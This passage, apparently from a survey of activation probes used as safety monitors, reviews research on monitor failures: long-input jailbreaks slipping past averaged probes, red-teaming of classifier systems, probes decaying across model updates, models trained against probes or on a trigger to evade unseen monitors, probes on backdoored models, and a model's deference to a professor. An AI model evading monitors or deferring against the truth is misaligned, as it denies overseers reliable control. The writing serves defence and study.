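Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on kinds of input that the training examples lacked. The probes did worst on long inputs. To make long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

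Averaging token scores can hide an attack in a long input. If each of an attack's 100 tokens scores +10 and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 88% of attacks.

The remedy was to look for the most suspicious passage instead of averaging over the whole prompt. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This table compares it with other detectors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they asked to judge the prompts:

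| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
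| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Taking a maximum can easily cause the opposite problem, false positives, because a longer prompt is more likely to produce a high score by chance. One design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The new design handled long inputs much better than disguised attacks. It missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives, about twice as many as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

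Combining the two detectors gave the best results. If the probe's score is very low or very high, that score determines the result, and cases in between go to Flash. With 8% of cases going to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either detector alone, though the uncertainties were wide. This work informed the probes that Google then put into public versions of Gemini.

### A probe that reads every layer

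Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe that joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long vector and scores every token, so they didn't have to choose a layer. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. Versions that read fewer layers did worse, so the probe benefited from not being limited to one location in the model.

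The probe is the first stage of a larger system. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the conversation, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second model's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 went to the second stage and 50 ended in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% more computation.

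Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight.

This design also provides some evidence that the errors of a probe and a text classifier are partly independent, at least on these attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and pairing the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. That may be true of some attacks, but the narratives that the Gemini probes misclassified are a reason not to count on it.

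### Information that a system carries but does not use

The main objection to this is that a system can contain information it doesn't use. Neuroscientists met this problem when they began training classifiers on brain scans. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

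Defenders of the dictum point out that a linear classifier adds up its inputs roughly as a neuron could. They argue that if such a simple classifier can extract the information, the brain can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that researchers rarely know what information a classifier is using.

A classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how strongly a brain area represents something. Most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Yet in one study, classifiers identified motion with 86% accuracy from scans of V1 and 65% from scans of MT. The likely cause is a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how the brain represents motion. Classifiers also failed to recover the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in monkeys, even though recordings from single neurons show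 that those areas strongly represent it.

Ritchie and colleagues contrast this research with brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Engineers who build these interfaces need a signal that reliably produces the right movement, and they draw no conclusions about what the neurons are for. A safety monitor has a similarly practical purpose, so the objection has much less force against it than against a theory of how the model works.

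Researchers who study language had a related worry, that a probe might learn the task itself rather than read information already present in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy at identifying parts of speech, and called the difference selectivity.

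| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until the control task shows how much the neural network could have memorised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

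Researchers still use versions of the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on models' step-by-step reasoning had an average AUROC 0.28 higher than control probes with shuffled labels in one model and 0.26 higher in another. A good result suggests that the information comes from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

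To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this for a probe that separates true from false statements in a model with 9 billion parameters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper ranks these features by how closely they match the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affect the model's answers. The two lists overlap by only about 12%.

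Removing the features on both lists changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed the answer in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's score. So the probe read some features that the model relied on, but mostly read others.

The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what influences its output varies by model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could often use directions in the activations to identify a concept's broader category. Those directions also had a fairly strong influence on the words predicted by two Llama models, but their influence was often weak in Qwen3 14B.

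### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Adding a probe's direction to the activations may also induce the behaviour it detects. Bajwa and Poesio tested the same directions for both detecting and inducing behaviour in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They found the directions mainly in two ways. Difference of means subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two groups of activations.

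A made-up example shows how the difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose the activations have two entries. The behaviour adds 1 to the first, and some unrelated property of the text adds the same random amount r to both. The difference of means is (1, 0), because r averages out. A probe along that direction gives either r or 1 + r, so it makes many mistakes if r varies a lot. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which subtracts the second entry from the first and cancels r. This direction detects the behaviour perfectly, although half of its weight is on an entry that the behaviour never affects. It is worse for producing the behaviour, because adding it to the activations also lowers the second entry, which the behaviour doesn't do.

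Earlier studies had suggested this pattern, with logistic regression better for detection and the difference of means better for steering. Bajwa and Poesio found it for two of their three behaviours. The AUROC values in this table are for kinds of text that the probes had not been trained on:

| Behaviour | Best detector | Best for steering | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
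| Deception | Logistic regression (0.72) | Difference of means | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression (0.77) | Difference of means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.88) | Logistic regression with learned attention | 19 | 6–10 |

The reversal for sycophancy is hard to interpret because the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best was never tested for steering, and it might have steered best too.

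The table's "steering" ranking is based on how far each direction moved the model's answer when someone asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio let the model write its own replies, the same interventions usually changed its behaviour very little. The strongest exception, for sycophancy, also made the replies much less coherent.

The best layers for detection and steering differed more clearly than the directions did. For high stakes and sycophancy, the best layer for detection came nine or ten layers after the best block for steering, so an engineer who intervened where the probe worked best would have chosen the wrong place. The study covered only one fairly small model, and Bajwa and Poesio used the difference of means to choose both sets of layers, which may have favoured that method. But the result fits Hase and colleagues' finding from causal tracing that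 where information shows up can be a poor guide to where to make a change.

### When the correlation breaks

A monitor needs only a signal that stays correlated with the behaviour. The averaging probes lost that correlation on long prompts because averaging over so much text diluted the signal. Knowing what Gemini used in its computation would not have prevented this.

The probes often relied on a narrower correlation than their builders had hoped. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on one new test where, as in the training examples, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the background information differed. On another test, where the replies themselves differed, no probe scored above 0.71. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.96 on that test, so model size may explain some of the failure. The way the training examples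 were constructed probably explains the rest.

A probe can also reliably detect something other than what the operator cares about. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) warns that success at detecting harmful inputs doesn't show that the model behaves safely. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes as risk detectors that cannot judge context. It cites a study of regulatory compliance in which probes often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the specific case. Such a probe could still be a useful first stage, provided something else makes the final decision.

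Prompting the model to classify its input can make the correlation hold more widely. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines a method in which the monitor adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message. The monitor reads the activations at that point and then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. Because the instruction makes the model do part of the classification, the probe no longer depends on what the model happened to compute about the message. Earlier work had found that such instructions help probes with unfamiliar kinds of input.

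Some probes can detect behaviour that was absent from their training examples. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested models they had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. They built probes from pairs of very general examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when the models would misbehave, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour.

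So a developer might detect the imagined twelve-character switch without knowing the string, if the state it produces resembles one the developer can produce another way. But Anthropic's researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so the result doesn't show that a behaviour that arose by accident would leave an equally clear signal.

Attackers are the main reason to care whether the model uses the signal. If only the truth probe relied on certain features, an attacker who could shift them might make the probe fail while leaving most of the model's answers unchanged. Developers can also train a model so that a monitor misses what it should catch, as *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes.

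## What model updates do to monitors and to located mechanisms

A probe's test results come from one version of a model, and developers rarely keep a model unchanged for long. They compress it to cut running costs, fine-tune it for a new purpose, or replace it with the next release. After such an update, an unchanged monitor reads activations from a model it was never tested on, and an existing map of a mechanism describes the old weights.

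### Twelve updates to two models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC again after each of up to twelve updates. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16. The other seven used LoRA to fine-tune the models on general instructions, safety or privacy.

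Three of the monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information. The fourth, a refusal monitor, was meant to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan placed each probe at six layers and trained it five times on different samples of the data, which gave 2,520 cases. The five versions of each probe are near-repeats, so the cases cover only about 500 distinct combinations.

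| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Engineers design quantization to preserve a model's output, and it mostly preserved the probes' accuracy too. Merging the LoRA changes into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the changes themselves rather than from how the model ran.

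Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the privacy monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Training on the monitored behaviour broke the privacy monitor, but safety training left the refusal monitor almost as good as before. Duan suspects that a narrow detail, such as whether a text contains someone's real personal data, varies along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts.

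AUROC understates some of the losses. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

### When the direction turns

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models therefore still contained the information, but the old probes' directions no longer matched it.

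A made-up example shows how much a turn can cost. Suppose that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by a vector of length 3, and that activations vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads along this vector separates the groups by 3 standard deviations. An update then turns the vector by an angle θ without changing its length. The frozen probe measures only the part that still extends along the old direction:

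separation = 3 · cos θ

Rotating the direction by 60 degrees halves the probe's signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The probe's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts it catches falls from 75% to 20%. A new probe along the new direction would again separate the groups by 3 standard deviations.

In real models, the turns can be smaller and do less harm to probes than this rule predicts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027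 on the main test and 0.053 on a second.

For the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the cosine rule predicts that an old probe keeps 82 to 86% of the separation available to a new one, but the old probes kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't read, and advises testing a probe directly instead of judging it by the angle.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also found that probes can last. Frozen probes kept their accuracy on unrelated facts after researchers fine-tuned models, including one with 70 billion parameters, to adopt quirks such as self-promotion.

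Further training can even make a property easier to read. Wu and Wei found that newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on the assistant versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, however many labels they used. But a working probe doesn't show that the model behaves as before. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes one run in which a model's accuracy at recalling instructions from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% during further training, while new probes for the same information showed no clear trend.

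### Realigning a probe without labels

A developer who has both versions of a model can repair a probe without labelling anything. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions, records each pair of activation vectors, and fits a matrix A that converts the new vectors into the old ones as closely as possible. The old probe then reads the converted vector:

score = w·(A h) + b

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard, but the typical results were better. The privacy probes started at about 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and scored 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment. Fitting the matrix to mismatched pairs of vectors made the probes worse, so the repair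 depends on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, called representational drift. Over several weeks, the neurons active at a given point in a familiar task can gradually change, even though the animal performs just as well. A decoder trained on recordings from the first week then becomes less accurate, but a new one trained on later recordings still works.

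Users of brain–machine interfaces have to deal with this. Small movements of the implanted electrodes add to it, because they change which neurons the device picks up. The usual remedy is to have the user attempt known movements and refit the decoder. Some newer systems align current neural activity with that of an earlier day without knowing what the user intended, much as Duan's method does.

Drift is easier to study in a language model than in a brain, because engineers can run the same prompt through the old and new versions, while neuroscientists can't test a new stimulus on a brain as it was last month. A model also drifts only when someone changes it, so its developer knows when to check.

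### When 1% becomes 15%

A model update can make a probe's alarm threshold unreliable even if the probe still ranks prompts as well as before. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, the same threshold flags about 9% of them, because it now catches any harmless prompt that used to score above 1.33. AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount.

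| Change to every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and thresholds, applied them across 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, and reported 18 main cases. At a target of 1%, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

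In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the first instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced its base model. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in the other 17 cases.

The one large fall in the alarm rate is more worrying. When version 0.2 of the Mistral assistant replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 74% to 37%, almost exactly as in the last row of the table, yet AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator might even have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement.

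Most of the large changes came from replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Of the eight updates to models that were already assistants, only two changed the rate this much. Shire and Kim warn that they tested the updates to assistants in a separate phase, with a different prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

Scores can also spread out while their mean stays the same. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores in the example rose from 1 to 1.5 and their mean stayed at 0, false alarms would rise from 1% to 6%. In a set of 63 cases across several layers, Shire and Kim used the mean and spread of the harmless scores to account for the change in the false-alarm rate, and were within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. With the mean alone, they were that close in 73%.

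None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria. This is surprising because more than 40% of Duan's fine-tuned cases had lost at least 0.05. Duan tested every probe at six layers and read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each model and averaged over tokens. Their probes lost up to 0.106 at other layers. But the studies also used different models and training data, and Shire and Kim regard the difference in results as unexplained.

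Tsatsos's results also look less reassuring at a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29 to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but 38 to 68% on the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

A developer can detect such a change by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold and scoring them again on the updated model. A check based on the mean and spread of their scores flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

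The developer can then use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%, without new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches as many harmful prompts as it did before the update. In the worst case, it caught 63%, down from 71%.

Realigning the activations does not remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved AUROC, but with one common way of fitting the matrix, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a matrix that could only rotate the activations, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, so some of the 111 repaired monitors may also have needed a new threshold.

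### Probes designed to move between models

A developer might avoid some of this work with a probe that doesn't depend on one model's activation directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an input by how similar it is to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g, and compute the angle between the input's vector and that of each anchor a:

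angle = arccos( g·a / (|g| |a|) )

The probe takes this list of angles as input. The list has one entry per anchor regardless of the model's size, so a probe trained on one model can run on another with different layers and dimensions. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label its behaviour.

An anchored probe for detecting unsafe replies did worse on another model than on its own. Its average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 with one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 with a second, and the losses were larger at a 10% false-alarm rate. Ordinary probes copied between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on trivia questions, even though the two models have the same number of layers and dimensions.

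Some probes fail completely when transferred to a new model. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model will solve a maths problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.78. The new model encoded the information, but the old probes couldn't read it, and the developer would need labelled examples from the new model to discover that they had failed.

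Bakker and Louizos also ran a test like Duan's, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse unsafe requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 of AUROC, and anchored probes lost at most 0.012. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10, and anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04.

The angles may not fully explain why these anchored probes lasted better than ordinary ones. The anchored probes combined six layers, while each ordinary probe read one. Anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary probes in most tests on the larger model. The comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary probe that combined the same six layers would have lasted as well.

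### Training against the probe

None of these updates used the monitor in training. A developer can also train on a probe's score, rewarding the model for activations that the probe rates as harmless. The model may then learn to produce those activations while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that would comply with harmful requests. With a frozen probe, the training penalty fell to zero, meaning the probe detected almost nothing wrong, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful compliance fell sharply. With a single linear probe, the same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63.

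The training had made the old probe useless, but new linear probes could still detect both properties afterwards. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and stayed at 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty.

The retrained models scored better, but they rarely refused a harmful request outright. Instead, they often produced broken text or changed the subject. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a chicken recipe. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get past this kind of training.

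Other training can defeat probes more broadly. Shire and Kim cite McGuinness and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to evade, whenever a trigger was present, monitors that weren't used in the training. So a developer who trains against one probe can't assume that a second probe, left out of the training, will remain reliable.

### Whether edits survive

People who want oversight to rest on a located mechanism might hope that the mechanism lasts longer than a readout. Edits to single facts are a good test of this because the editor knows exactly which weights changed.

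*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models forgot edited facts more easily during fine-tuning than facts from their original training. It suggests this is because an edit is concentrated in the edited layer, while ordinary knowledge is probably spread over several. If so, concentrating an edit in one layer makes it easier to locate but also easier to lose during fine-tuning.

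*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) likewise found that edits often decayed, especially in smaller models and when fine-tuning changed all the weights. Sometimes the model's final answer was neither the original nor the edited one.

The two studies differ on whether a developer can protect an edit by leaving the edited layer out of fine-tuning. In the first, doing so helped preserve the edit. The second reports that fine-tuning only the unedited layers could be an effective way to remove edits.

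The formula behind ROME, the method that edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, suggests how an edit can fail even if the weights it changed stay the same. The edited matrix applies its full correction to the vector k that represented "Space Needle" at the time of the edit. If training in earlier layers then rotates that vector by 60 degrees, the matrix applies only half of the correction (cos 60° = 0.5), under the simplifying assumptions used earlier. The edit follows the same rule as the frozen probe because both depend on a direction in the activations that other weights produce.

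### Whether circuits survive

Some mechanisms persist through model updates. Tsatsos describes a study by Prakash and colleagues (2024) of how a model tracks which object has which property. They found that the same components performed the same function after fine-tuning, only more strongly.

Connections between components seem to change more than the components themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits for mathematical tasks during fine-tuning and found that connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. So a list of the components involved may stay roughly correct after the description of how they work together is out of date.

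*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for anchoring, the bias that pulls an estimate towards a recently mentioned number. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared about 65% of their most important connections. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66 to 71%, so instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most only slightly more than changing the prompt did.

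Other circuits changed far more. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) tracked the 300 most important connections behind a bias in favour of one's own group and against outsiders. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept about 90% of them, while Llama 2 kept 2% of its own-group circuit. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its own-group circuit but 84% of a circuit for both sides of the bias combined. Someone who checked only one of these two circuits would have misjudged how much the other had changed.

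Hanna and colleagues' grammar circuits showed that low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism has changed. Even when overlap is high, a correctly labelled component may come to respond to other inputs, because, as Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift*, a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but become active in different patterns.

A developer could try to keep the parts responsible for safety fixed while training the rest. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found no clean way to separate the two in five Llama and Qwen models. The parts of weight space that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, so freezing those parts would probably limit what the model could learn.

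### What to check after an update

To check a monitor, the developer first runs a quick test: score the stored harmless prompts on the new model, count the false alarms, and move the threshold if necessary. Measuring how many harmful cases the monitor still catches requires stored, labeled examples. If the monitor no longer ranks cases well, the developer can realign it or train a new one. Duan could use facts known before the update, such as the layer and the type of training, to partly predict which probes would fail. These predictions help a developer with many monitors decide where to start.

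After a model update, someone has to repeat the intervention on a located mechanism to check that it still changes the behaviour and still leaves other abilities alone. Both tests are manageable when the location is already known. Finding out whether another part of the model now produces the behaviour too is much harder, because it requires a new search, which can take weeks.

The developer can at least compare the two model files to see which weights changed. That comparison can't replace the tests, because a part with unchanged weights may receive different inputs, as the example of the edited fact shows.

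None of these studies tracked a probe and a located mechanism for the same behaviour through the same updates, so they don't settle which lasts longer. They give little reason to expect that located mechanisms generally outlast probes. A probe's clearest advantage is that checking whether its alarm rate has changed takes only minutes.

A location may do better when the developer has deleted something that ordinary text never uses. Suppose the developer has disabled the imagined twelve-character switch by setting its neuron's outgoing weight to zero. Standard training adjusts that weight in proportion to the neuron's activation, which is zero on any text without the string. Fine-tuning on ordinary text therefore leaves the weight at zero, and the developer can confirm this by checking one number. LoRA is less safe because it builds its changes to a whole matrix from a few shared vectors, so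 it can move the deleted weight away from zero while learning something else.

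## What an audit can certify

A developer can open its own model file and check that a weight is still zero, but people outside the company usually have to take its word for the result. Independent auditors can examine the model and report what they find. What they can reasonably certify depends on which property they tested, and these properties are easy to confuse.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published two case studies of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. They tested separately whether a behaviour is localizable and whether a monitor can detect it. They distinguished four properties. Suppose a model writes "I compared the buffer's size with the input" and then declares a program safe.

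- **Visibility** means that an observer can read that sentence, whether or not it is true.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness** means that the sentence matches the computation behind the answer. The activations have to encode the comparison, and that encoding has to influence the verdict.
- **Behavioural monitorability** means that a particular monitor, given the reasoning or the answer, detects some property of interest better than a baseline does on new cases. A stronger monitor may succeed where a weaker one fails.
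- **Mechanistic localizability** means that someone can isolate a compact part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.

These two studies test whether evidence for one property is also evidence for another. Monitorability is close to readability by a probe, but the monitors in these studies read text rather than activations, so the studies can't show whether a probe or a located mechanism makes the better monitor.

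### Security reasoning and a weak jury

In the first study, a model with 14 billion parameters examined 200 pieces of code and judged whether each contained a security flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. Li and colleagues then had the model reread its own explanations and trained probes on the resulting activations. As mentioned earlier, these probes did about as well as classifiers that read only the text. They also did no better relative to those classifiers on the model's own explanations than on a larger model's. If the probes had picked up the computation behind the model's answers, they should have had an advantage on its own explanations, so they were probably just detecting what the text contained.

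To test for a causal effect, the researchers held the activations at their average value along one probe's direction while the model wrote a new answer. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. In 13 of the 27 cases where the original explanation had identified a vulnerability, the new one did not.

This is fairly weak evidence that the direction matters. The p-values were 0.051 for the changed verdicts and 0.034 for the missing step, with no correction for multiple tests. Only 36 of the 59 pairs had verdicts that could be compared, because the others included an answer that couldn't be parsed. One random direction changed 11 verdicts, so the probe's direction is hardly a selective control.

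A jury of three language models then graded the explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors were given the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. The jury's grade matched the human grade in 42% of the 59 cases, whereas a grade of "correct" for every explanation would have matched in 53%. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect explanations as incorrect, and most of the other 30 as partially correct.

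All three jurors accepted a false claim in one of the explanations, that null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. A null character marks the end of a piece of text in C. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough.

Given the same material, two human graders agreed with each other at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the jury agreed with either of them at about 0.15. The jury's failure doesn't show that the model's reasoning was unfaithful, since a monitor can judge badly even when it has all the information it needs.

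The 42% probably understates how well a jury would do on ordinary cases, because the test deliberately included many cases that a monitor had misjudged. On the simpler question of whether an explanation was fully correct, the jury was right 66% of the time against a baseline of 53%, though the difference could be due to chance. A jury of models from three companies reached 71% in an exploratory test.

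### Deference to a professor

In the second study, Li and colleagues asked whether successfully monitoring a behaviour means having found its mechanism. They gave the same model 398 multiple-choice questions, then added a note that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. With the note, the model chose the professor's answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the note. For example, it had correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the note attributed that answer to the professor.

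Another language model correctly identified whether the note had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced test. But it had the answer key, and in this test every changed answer was the professor's and every unchanged answer was correct. Comparing the final answers with the key would have given the same score without reading any of the reasoning. An operator would rarely have such a key, since someone who already had the correct answers would have little reason to use the assistant.

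To look for a mechanism, the researchers patched activations from the run without the note into the run with it. They measured the effect with a restoration ratio:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the professor's answer. If m is 4 without the note, −2 with it and 1 after patching, R is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the note's effect. Li and colleagues set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. They then compared the average R in cases where the model had deferred with the average in control cases where it had not. If a site is responsible for deference, the average should be higher in the first group.

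None of the researchers' seven tests established such a site. One, a scan of six layers and the last 24 tokens of the input, gave an encouraging result, but it covered 144 places, and some will look promising by chance. When the researchers patched the selected places together, the control cases showed more restoration than the deferring ones. The same happened when they chose places using some cases and tested them on others.

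These negative results are hard to interpret, partly because R measures the share of the note's effect that patching reverses. Suppose the note lowers m from 4 to only 3.5 in a control case, and patching brings it back to 4. R is then 1, twice its value in the earlier example, although the patch moved the score by 0.5 points rather than 3. The controls can therefore have a higher R even if the patch moves the score much more in the deferring cases. The mechanism may also be spread over many parts, or lie somewhere the tests didn't cover.

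People can detect a behaviour without having found its mechanism, although the answer key made detection unusually easy here. Li and colleagues don't conclude that deference has no compact mechanism.

### A licensing statement for a probe

Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to attach a short "licensing statement" that sets out what the evidence permits people to conclude. The statement names the property, the models and cases tested, the material the monitor reads, and the baseline. It also marks each step between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every step it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those steps are only assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

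Suppose a company wants to run the security probe on a coding assistant to flag replies that identify a vulnerability.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Monitorability of whether a reply identifies a vulnerability, real or not |
| Scope | One 14-billion-parameter model and 200 code-analysis tasks |
| What the monitor reads | Activations at one layer, averaged over up to 256 tokens, while the model rereads finished text |
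| Baselines | Guessing, and a classifier that reads the same text |
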